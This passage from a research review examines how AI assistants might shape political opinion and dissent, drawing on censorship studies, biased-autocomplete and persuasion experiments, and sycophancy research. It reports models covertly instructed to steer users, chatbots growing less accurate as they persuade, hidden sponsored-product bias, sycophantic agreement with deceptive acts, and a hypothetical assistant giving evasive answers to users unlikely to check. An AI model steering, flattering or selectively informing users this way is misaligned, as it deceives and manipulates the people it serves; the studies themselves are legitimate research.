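Copying published posts misses anything that a website blocks before publication, so King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, wrote 1,200 posts of their own and submitted them through accounts on 100 sites. Each account submitted one post about a protest or similar event and one about other news. One of the two supported the government and the other criticized it. The researchers randomized which post was critical, which went first and which events they covered. Posts about protests and similar events were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other news from the same weeks. Again, it made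 no consistent difference whether a post was for or against the government. Automatic filters held back 40% of the submissions, and 63% of those never appeared. The filters matched keywords so crudely that they caught slightly more posts in favor of the government than against it.

### Challenges to the finding

The experiment is strong evidence about how censors treat a post from an unknown account, but it doesn't show that criticism is safe in China. King and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure self-censorship or the effect of arresting bloggers. If the boldest critics are in prison or have stopped writing, the criticism that remains online comes from people who had reason to think they wouldn't be punished for it.

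Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that a significant portion of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official campaigns asking the public to comment on policy proposals, so some of the criticism had been invited. Censors would leave those comments alone, and may be less tolerant of uninvited criticism. Gueorguiev and Malesky conclude that a more cautious version of the study's original claim is right.

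The writer's identity also matters. In *Who not what*, Gallagher and Miller (2021) studied leaked documents from a Chinese social media company to learn which users it reported to the government. A post's content mattered less than they had expected from earlier work, and its author's influence mattered more. Researchers who post from new accounts with no followers can't detect this.

Censors also leave up, at least for a while, much more about protest than the 2013 results suggest. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, searched 13.2 billion posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and found more than 2.5 million about protests. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of sites, because the 2013 study left out short-message services such as Weibo. Some of the 2.5 million posts also disappeared after the data company copied them.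 But deletion is often too slow to stop a post from spreading. *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024) estimates that about a third of the people who would have read a censored post read it before it is deleted.

The posts helped protests spread between cities. Qin and colleagues measured how closely Weibo linked each pair of cities by counting reposts on unrelated subjects, and compared how protests spread before and after the service started in 2009. They found that, because of Weibo, a protest in one city made protests elsewhere in the next two days about 34% more likely than average. They estimate that the largest wave of protests in 2013 would have reached cities with about 6% of China's population without Weibo, and nearly 15% with it. Hardly any posts helped people organize. In a random sample of 1,000 posts about protests, 15 called for action and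 two gave a time and place. Most described what had happened and why people were angry. Learning that others were protesting seems to have been enough to prompt more protests, though the anger may also have spread.

The government had a reason to tolerate this. Qin and colleagues found that Weibo posts could be used to predict, one day ahead, most of the protests and strikes they studied, and to identify officials who would face corruption charges up to a year later. In May 2013, after people in Chengdu used Weibo to call for a Saturday protest against a chemical plant, the city turned that weekend into working days and required students to be in school. A few hundred people protested, while a similar protest in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000.

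### Rulers who manage information

In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many modern dictators survive mainly by convincing people that they govern well, whereas earlier dictators relied on terror. In their data, mass violence became less common among autocrats who took power in recent decades.

*A Theory of Informational Autocracy* (2020) models a country whose citizens can't directly observe whether their leader is competent. They judge from their own living standards, state propaganda, and what a better-informed elite tells them through independent media. An incompetent leader can pay for propaganda, buy the elite's silence, censor its messages or strengthen the police. The money for all of this comes from citizens, which lowers the living standards by which they judge him. He can survive this way unless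 the economy does so badly that no amount of propaganda can hide it.

Peru fits the theory well. Montesinos bought silence, worried more about television than newspapers, and lost control when the economy was weak. He also called it madness to have a prominent opponent killed. But McMillan and Zoido note that he ran death squads, whose victims were mostly peasants and students. His government therefore limited its violence mainly where people would notice it.

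China fits the theory less easily, because its censors leave up posts that call officials corrupt and incompetent, which is odd if rulers depend on looking competent. One possible explanation is that much of this criticism concerns local officials, whom the central government can then replace. Gallagher and Miller's evidence also fits the theory, which predicts that rulers will worry most about well-informed people with an audience. And China never stopped arresting its critics, so it was always a mixture of the two types.

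The theory implies that AI assistants' effect on average opinion matters more than whether they make opinions converge. A leader who depends on a reputation for competence gains if assistants give everyone slightly more flattering answers about the economy, even if people still disagree as much as before.

### Access without the habit of using it

All of these accounts assume that people want the hidden information and that someone stops them from getting it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) tested whether people want it in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, a study of about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave a random group free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half of the students who were given access and nothing else never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

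Other students received the same access and were also encouraged to use it, including through quizzes that rewarded answers they could find in foreign news. These students started reading foreign news and continued after the encouragement stopped. They learned about events that censors had hidden, became more pessimistic about China's economy and trusted their government less. Their roommates learned only a little of this from them. Chen and Yang calculate that censorship could survive even if many more citizens had uncensored access, because few would look for political news and those few would pass little of it on.

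The students were young, educated and living in the capital, and the news they had been missing was about their own government. They could switch for free and mostly didn't, apparently because they didn't know what they were missing. Two American assistants differ far less than Chinese state media and *The New York Times* do, but the result still weakens the common reassurance about steering that users can always switch. Someone who asks the same assistant about everything is in a position similar to the students' if its answers start leaving things out.

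Habit can also work against a ruler. The encouragement lasted only months, but its effects continued after it ended. An assistant that routinely offered foreign or opposing sources could have much the same effect on users who would never have looked for them. Whether people's habits protect a ruler would then depend on what the assistant does by default.

### Broadcasters and assistants compared

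Control of AI assistants today is about as concentrated as control of television was in Peru. Montesinos had five private channels and a cable service to deal with, while three assistants account for most of today's market. But $1.5 million a month would be too little to influence Google, so a government would have to offer contracts, regulatory favors or help in court. Montesinos also used favors of this kind, giving the owner of Channel 13 business and judicial help in return for firing a popular commentator. A small country's government has less power over a foreign AI company than Montesinos had over Ivcher, although it can block the product or, as China does, censor the models that its own companies build.

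A captured TV channel is easier to detect than a captured assistant. Everyone in Peru could watch the same evening news, and a candidate whose press conference never aired knew it at once. An assistant answers in private, and its answers vary with the wording of the question and sometimes with what it has stored about the user. Outsiders had no way to examine Montesinos's planning meetings, whereas researchers can put the same question to an assistant thousands of times, but they can't see what it told other people.

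Montesinos let educated readers have critical newspapers while he controlled the tabloids and television that most people relied on. A steered assistant could in principle target people more finely, because it answers each user separately. It could give frank answers to users who seem likely to check them and evasive answers to the rest. A government with access to these private conversations would also get some of the information that China's government got from Weibo, because it could read complaints that other citizens could not see.

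Assistants are also worse at spreading news that nobody is looking for. Channel N showed the Kouri tape to people who had turned on the television for something else. An assistant mostly answers questions, and few people would think to ask whether the intelligence chief had been filmed paying a congressman. Those who did ask would learn about the bribe but not how many others knew, whereas the people around the screens in Lima could see each other watching. If people get their news from assistants instead of broadcasts, some of that shared knowledge could disappear even if every answer is accurate and nobody has paid a bribe.

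## Autocomplete that takes a side, and chatbots told to persuade

An owner or government can steer users through an assistant only if a biased assistant changes what people think. Researchers have tested this by having paid participants write or chat for a few minutes with an assistant deliberately biased toward one side of an issue, then report their own opinions. These experiments are good evidence of how a biased assistant could affect opinions in one sitting, but not of how ordinary assistants affect their users over years.

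### Suggestions that favor one side

Autocomplete, now common in email programs and word processors, offers to finish a writer's sentence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest, in two groups, saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. The model had hidden instructions to argue to one group that social media was good for society and to the other that it was bad. The researchers had to repeat the instruction just before each writer's latest sentence, because the model's suggestions otherwise tended to support the opposite view when a writer argued strongly for it.

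People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterward, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion about as far the other way. Haste explains part of the effect on the posts, since people who finished quickly leaned further toward the assistant's side, but people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences also leaned that way.

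In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) then tested more political topics in two experiments with 2,582 participants. They preregistered both, recording their plans in advance so that they couldn't pick whichever analysis looked best afterward. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favor testing. A third had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

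The researchers hid the key question among unrelated ones in a later survey. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group averaged nearly half a point closer to the model's side than the group that wrote alone, equivalent to almost half the group moving one point. Reading the list had a weaker effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested text, but these users selected themselves and may differ from the rest in other ways.

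For the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks in advance. They then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant answering a question about the death penalty typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who received suggestions moved from their earlier positions toward those in the suggestions, while people who wrote alone did not.

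Few users noticed the bias. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of writers thought the suggestions were unbalanced when the model shared their opinion, and 30% when it didn't. This weakens competition as a protection against steering, because people who think their assistant is balanced have no reason to switch.

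### Coming to believe what one has written

Psychologists have long known that getting people to write about a topic can change what they think about it. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible reasons. Under self-perception theory, people work out their own attitudes partly by looking at what they do, so someone who has just written in favor of testing concludes that she supports it. Under cognitive dissonance theory, people find it uncomfortable to disagree with their own essay, and changing their minds removes the discomfort. The third explanation, biased scanning, is that writing brings one side's arguments to mind, and people are still thinking of them when they take the survey.

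The experiments weren't designed to separate these explanations, but the list's weaker effect suggests that writing matters in addition to the arguments. The effect on people who accepted no suggestions is harder to explain, since they hadn't written the model's words.

People writing with autocomplete may have adopted its ideas. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analyzed the logs of 1,291 sessions, all on the question about social media. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic such as addiction or loneliness roughly quadrupled the odds that the topic appeared in a person's essay, and raised by 65% the odds that the person wrote about it in their own words. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment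 because the suggestions "weren't wrong".

The interviews also help explain why people noticed so little. Participants felt in control because they could delete anything, and they mostly accepted only what they agreed with. But the assistant had selected the ideas they were agreeing with. People with an assistant also covered a narrower range of topics than people without one, so their texts became more alike in addition to their opinions shifting. In the same way, a citizen drafting a letter about a postponed election could approve every sentence and still leave out an objection she would have thought of alone.

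Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is not strictly causal. Autocomplete continues what a person has already typed, so someone who was going to write about addiction anyway will see more suggestions about addiction. Some participants also responded to suggestions they disliked by arguing the opposite.

### Chatbots told to persuade

A chatbot can also argue with its user directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effects below are differences in average agreement, in percentage points, from a control group that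 had no persuasive conversation.

| Chatbot or method | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Average of all the conditions tested | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | 9.1 |
| Instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible | 8.3 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 10.6 |
| Most persuasive combination of methods (estimate) | 15.9 |
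| The same combination, among people who disagreed at first | 26.5 |

The right instruction made chatbots 27% more persuasive (from 8.3 to 10.6 in the table). Training them to persuade raised the effect by as much as 51%. The most effective method used a separate model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, to predict how much a reply would shift a person's view. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as that of the older GPT-4o. On the big commercial models it added only about 0.6 points.

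A small opposition group could therefore build a chatbot about as persuasive as a large company's, but the group's chatbot wouldn't already have a billion users.

Chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. They persuaded best when they made many factual claims, but the ones that made the most claims got more of them wrong. When told to argue with facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. One model that was told to make things up became less accurate and no more persuasive. An owner could probably steer users nearly as well with true statements chosen from one side, which would give a fact-checker nothing to correct.

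Tailoring the argument to the individual made surprisingly little difference. Giving the chatbot a participant's opinions and reasons, and in some versions details such as age and party, never added more than a point. This slightly eases the fear that a steered assistant could target each user separately, though the assistant could still use what it knows about users to decide which ones to leave alone.

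The owner of an AI assistant may be able to shift users' opinions without asking it to persuade them. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people talk aloud about feminism with GPT-4o, which had been told to hold a position but not to persuade anyone. People's opinions moved toward whichever position the model held, and moved further when that position was pro-feminist. Their opinions also became more pro-feminist when the model had no assigned position. It may therefore be easier for an owner to steer opinion in a direction the model already leans.

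Chatbots persuade better than skilled people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the positions they expected to argue best, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes, because the advantage disappeared when the researchers made the chatbot write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

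The 48% figure is striking because shifts among opponents matter most for dissent. But agreeing with a policy is very different from deciding not to protest or deciding to obey an order. The test that came closest to measuring action in these experiments let participants give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

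All of these people had also agreed to take part and were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether many people would stay in a long, demanding political conversation with a chatbot outside a survey. In the United States, Pew's 8% suggests that relatively few ask about elections at all. Autocomplete, by contrast, reaches anyone who is writing, including people who would never choose to discuss politics with a machine.

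### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the original shift remained a month after people talked with GPT-4o. In their experiments with debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversation, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered participants a new choice about 4.5 months later.

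Studies of other attitudes differ on how quickly the effects fade. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made Democrats feel warmer toward Republicans, but most of the effect was gone within a week. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a shift in moral judgments that was still there after two weeks, though in a sample of only about 50 people. For autocomplete, Dolan notes that nobody yet knows whether the shift lasts or whether repeated use adds to it.

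A short-lived effect can be enough if it comes at the right moment. For example, a government that needs people to stay at home on one particular Monday doesn't need to change their minds permanently.

The effect of repetition is the bigger unknown, and a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose a user has one steered conversation a month, each one shifts her views by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives each month. If the effects add up, her total shift just after a conversation rises from 10 points to 14, then 15.6, and levels off near 17. If later conversations only repeat arguments she has already heard, it may never get much above 10. But if each conversation also left a permanent shift of 2 points, close to what remained in the longest follow-up, the permanent shifts alone would total 24 points after a year. We can't tell from single-session experiments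 which of these is closest to the truth.

### Warnings that failed and warnings that worked

In the second autocomplete experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others just afterward. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure made a detectable difference, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

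Warnings about chatbots have worked better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to talk each of them out of such a belief in three exchanges. Some had first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Others read the same warning along with facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party. Another group read only that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to prevent it.

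In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short lesson on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The lesson explained that LLMs can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this extra detail made no significant difference.

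| Experiment | What people learned | Change in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The autocomplete is biased | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI may be biased despite efforts to prevent it | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT's training data favor the other party | Down 23% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same, plus Altman's links to that party | Down 28% |
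| Orchinik and Rand | LLMs can have instructions to persuade or manipulate | Down 46% |

With the more specific version included, Orchinik and Rand put the overall reduction at 48%.

It is unknown why warnings failed with autocomplete, but there are three plausible explanations. One is the wording. The warnings that worked gave people a reason to think the chatbot was working against them, or at least might have a motive, while the vague one described bias as a flaw that companies are trying to fix. Naaman says people were told the autocomplete AI would be biased, whereas Science News likens the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. If it read like that notice, its failure is not surprising. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) fits this explanation. In that study, one group learned only that they were talking to an AI. Another also saw the chatbot's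 full instructions and a banner, visible throughout the chat, stating that its task was to change their opinion. Disclosing this intent reduced persuasion.

Another explanation is the tool itself, since a person who distrusts a chatbot can argue with it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and disputed more of what ChatGPT told them. Writers can't argue with autocomplete, and its suggestions become part of their own essays, often in their own words. If people are persuaded by what they have written themselves, doubts about the source may come too late to help.

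The autocomplete experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Its 1,097 participants were apparently split into four groups of about 270. If a warning had reduced a half-point shift by the same 28%, the difference would have been only about 0.14 points, which is easy to miss with groups of that size. Even halving the effect can be hard to detect. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, with 1,216 people in three groups, the general warning fell just short of statistical significance on its own. Testing one warning on users of both tools, with the same topics and larger groups, would help settle the question.

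Someone who secretly steers an assistant won't warn its users, and users are poor at detecting bias on their own. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping chatbot pushed sponsored products. When it was told to hide this, about 10% of users detected the bias. Even with an explicit warning and prominent "Sponsored" labels, only about a third did.

Warnings can also protect a ruler from accurate criticism. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was told to be truthful and argued for the view most economists hold. Without a warning, 34% of people completely reversed their mistaken belief, but after the strongest warning only 22% did. A president could weaken the effect of accurate but unflattering answers about him by telling his supporters that the assistant is on the other side. Orchinik and Rand's warning names no party and did not measurably reduce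 trust in AI, so it may be less open to this kind of abuse. They haven't yet tested whether it also makes people resist a chatbot that is right.

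## Ordinary conversations: do they narrow opinion?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the assistant which view to promote. Everyday assistants usually have no such instruction, so their effect on opinion needs its own test. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested this with 4,088 Americans and six models from different companies: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The models' only standing instruction in political conversations was not to reveal their name or maker.

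Participants rated policy proposals from 0 to 10, talked with a model for about ten minutes and rated the proposals again. The 65 proposals included a wealth tax and ID checks for voters, and half of the 12 topics they covered concerned how chatbots should behave. About a quarter of the participants, chosen at random as a control group, talked about travel instead.

All the proposals came from deliberative polls that a Stanford laboratory ran between 2019 and 2023. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them talk in small groups and question experts with opposing views. Then they survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues consider this a fair way to change minds, so they used it as a standard for judging the assistants.

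Average opinion moved in similar directions in both settings. Proposals that gained support among the deliberating citizens also tended to gain it among people who had discussed them with an assistant, but not among those who had talked about travel. About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Step 2 of the argument, that an assistant changes what its user thinks, seems to hold for ordinary conversations too. The shifts were modest compared with those produced by chatbots told to persuade.

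The conversations did not make opinions more alike. The standard deviation, the typical distance of an opinion from the average, rose by 0.11 on the questions about American policy and by 0.10 on the questions about chatbots. In the original deliberative polls it had fallen by 0.13. The difference from the control group had a p-value of 0.07, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5%, so the increase may not be real, but a sizable fall looks unlikely. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican barely changed after the conversations, whereas it narrowed by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls.

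People's opinions depended little on which assistant they used, even though they rated GPT-5 as less accurate and less enjoyable than most of the others. The models' effects differed significantly on only one topic, emissions targets, with a p-value of 0.01. Across twelve tests, chance would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. If the models do have similar effects, users of rival assistants would shift the same way on average but disagree as much as before.

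### Decisions that moved closer together

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why opinions didn't converge, but they didn't test this. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied sycophancy directly in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They had about 1,500 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to invest some money, or how much tax an imaginary person owes. Participants read about each decision and said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked for up to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some conversations, the researchers also instructed the assistant to help people feel confident in their leaning.

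Even without that instruction, the assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favored the participant's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. It still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without an assistant, the two groups' average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and talking to the ordinary assistant reduced that gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. The more sycophantic version, in which 77% of the considerations favored the participant's leaning, left the gap about the same as with no assistant.

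Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 specialist researchers, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push the camps apart. The camps instead moved 0.13 standard deviations closer, on the slightly different measure used to compare the predictions with the result.

The most likely explanation is the other 38% of the considerations. Someone leaning toward a generous gift has probably already thought of the reasons for generosity, so one good reason against it may count for more than several in favor. In one conversation, a participant wanted to sign up for many paid counting jobs. The assistant agreed that this could earn more money but warned that repetitive work often feels longer than people expect. The participant got useful information along with encouragement. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary assistant also made smaller errors.

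The opinions of people who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than those of people who used them less. But participants chose how often to use the tools, so the comparison can't show how years of AI advice would change any one person's opinions.

### Why the results differ

Hewitt and colleagues' experiment measured the spread of everyone's opinions, while Conlon and Schwardmann's measured the gap between two camps' averages. Suppose four people rate the postponed election at 2, 4, 6 and 8, where a low score means opposition. The two opponents average 3 and the two supporters average 7, a gap of 4 points. After talking to an assistant, the firm opponent moves from 2 to 1 and the firm supporter from 8 to 9. The mild opponent and mild supporter change sides, moving from 4 to 7 and from 6 to 3.

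| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the original opponents | 3 | 4 |
| Average of the original supporters | 7 | 6 |
| Gap between the camps | 4 | 2 |
| Average distance from the overall mean | 2 | 3 |
| People at 3 or below, who oppose it in public | 1 | 2 |

The gap between camps has halved, but opinions are more spread out and the number of public opponents has doubled. A narrower gap is therefore poor evidence that dissent has weakened.

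This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between the parties didn't narrow in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment either. But party is only a rough guide to someone's initial view on a particular question. Plenty of Republicans may have already favored more solar power.

Another possible explanation is that some of the decisions had correct answers. An assistant can help two people work out the same tax bill, but calculation can't settle whether to have a wealth tax. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between tasks with a correct answer and tasks that depended on personal preference, which counts against this explanation. One of their tasks asked how much people would support a hypothetical policy that raised household incomes by $5,000 and caused 10% inflation.

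People's stake in the issue probably matters more. Participants had learned about the inflation policy minutes earlier, and no party had told them what to think of it. Many people have held a view on voter ID for years and share it with their friends. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is involved. Opposition to a ruler usually involves both, so the experiment on political opinions is the better guide here. Its result is uncertain, and the true contrast may be that decisions moved closer together while opinions stayed as far apart as before.

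### Agreement with whoever is asking

Sycophancy is common in models from different companies. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models, and every one gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In their experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiments compared sycophantic AI with AI set up to avoid sycophancy, so they don't show how participants would have behaved without AI.

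*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Rathje, Ye and colleagues, who ran them, warn of AI "echo chambers" because people like sycophantic chatbots and don't notice the sycophancy, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. But Conlon and Schwardmann report that the standard models in those experiments had no effect on political attitudes, and that models made explicitly more or less sycophantic affected them only sometimes.

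Companies might make assistants more sycophantic if users reward it, but the evidence on whether users do is mixed. Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy* describes research in which participants rated sycophantic answers as better and more trustworthy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, found the extra-sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Users may want some validation but find more of it annoying.

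Sycophancy may also make people too certain. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule with feedback from a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann read the results as a sign that AI can strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model by Kartik Chandra of MIT and colleagues in which a chatbot that keeps agreeing can lead even a perfectly rational user into false beliefs.

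This evidence counts against step 3, the claim that the changes go in the same direction across users, because a sycophantic assistant gives different people different answers. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) tested 31 models and found that their answers on the environment shifted to match the user's stated ideology. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports that researchers at UNESCO and University College London could quickly get popular models to abandon established scientific facts by pushing back.

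A citizen who asks an AI assistant whether her complaint about the government is fair will probably get encouragement, which may make her bolder. An aide who asks whether the president could ignore a court ruling may get encouragement too, and the aide is in a better position to act on it. Nobody has tested how sycophancy affects people with that kind of power. If it has the effect Cheng and colleagues found in personal conflicts, it would make officials more certain they were right when a colleague's objection might otherwise have stopped them.

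### Political discussion after ChatGPT's launch

Experiments last minutes, so it helps to look at what people wrote once they could use an assistant whenever they liked. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. It compared how comments changed after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 with how they had changed around the same date a year earlier. It measured a comment's political slant by whether its vocabulary was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Republicans, for example, tend to call the estate tax the "death tax."

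After the launch, liberal authors' comments became more liberal and conservative authors' comments more conservative. The shift was only 0.003 on a scale from -1 to 1, but most comments are so close to neutral that a shift of this size would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. The shift was larger among people who commented less often, whose writing also began to look more like AI text. Comments on both sides became slightly less hostile.

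Replies that looked AI-assisted leaned toward the slant of the message they answered, which made replies to allies more partisan and replies to opponents more moderate. The effect was stronger among allies. Wang and colleagues attribute this leaning to sycophancy.

This explanation depends on a weak detector. It gave the average comment a 29% probability of being human, although ChatGPT did not exist for nine of the twelve months in the data. Wang and colleagues treated the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted, a group that must include many people who write formally. The detector may still pick up a change over time, but it can't identify which replies an assistant helped write.

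Other events could also explain the timing. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false launch dates three weeks, six months and a year earlier, and found no similar shift. That makes the midterm elections of early November an unlikely cause, but it can't rule out events after the launch, such as a congressional committee's criminal referral of Donald Trump on December 19. The data cover only ChatGPT's first three months. Wang and colleagues also stress that the data show what people posted rather than what they believed.

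If they are right, convergence and polarization can happen together. Each side's comments moved away from the other side's, while individual replies moved closer to the posts they answered, so allies in such a forum disagree less with each other. That could matter a good deal for dissent, because a president usually expects criticism from the other party and finds it harder to dismiss criticism from his own supporters. Few voters in Graham and Svolik's experiment turned against their own candidate over an undemocratic position. Assistants that help people agree with their own side could make such voters even rarer, while the country as a whole would look more divided.

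### A lean toward existing policy

An assistant can also favor one side without anyone intending it. In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović (2026) found that language models tend to favor whatever is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of their tests. A political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should have to pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

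The researchers wrote 24 dilemmas of this kind and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Across 28,800 answers, six chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers, so switching assistants would do little to avoid this tendency to favor existing plans.

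Some of the effect could come from a simpler habit of answering "no". In a separate study covered by PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models tended to do this even when a logically equivalent question called for "yes". In the turbine example, answering "no" to either the pause or the repeal leaves things as they are. The bias isn't universal, since the chatbots didn't clearly favor the status quo in advice on recipes or home heating.

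People have the same bias. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large representative sample rated a proposed town layout lower than an identical existing one. So Wynes and colleagues' result alone doesn't show that a chatbot is more conservative than the neighbor someone might have asked instead. The study that PsyPost describes did compare models with people, and found that models were more likely to endorse doing nothing in moral dilemmas.

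Such a lean could help or hurt dissenters, depending on who wants the change. Supporters of a movement that demands new elections or the breakup of a monopoly would get discouraging advice more often than its opponents, because they are asking for something new. A president who tried to seize power by postponing an election would also be asking for something new, so the lean would at first favor the people resisting him. Once the postponement had been in force for a year, it would be the existing policy, and the lean would favor him by discouraging people from reversing it. These examples go well beyond the dilemmas tested by Wynes and colleagues, who didn't measure whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

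Doing nothing also means different things depending on who is asking. It means staying home for someone deciding whether to march, and not shooting for a police officer ordered to shoot.

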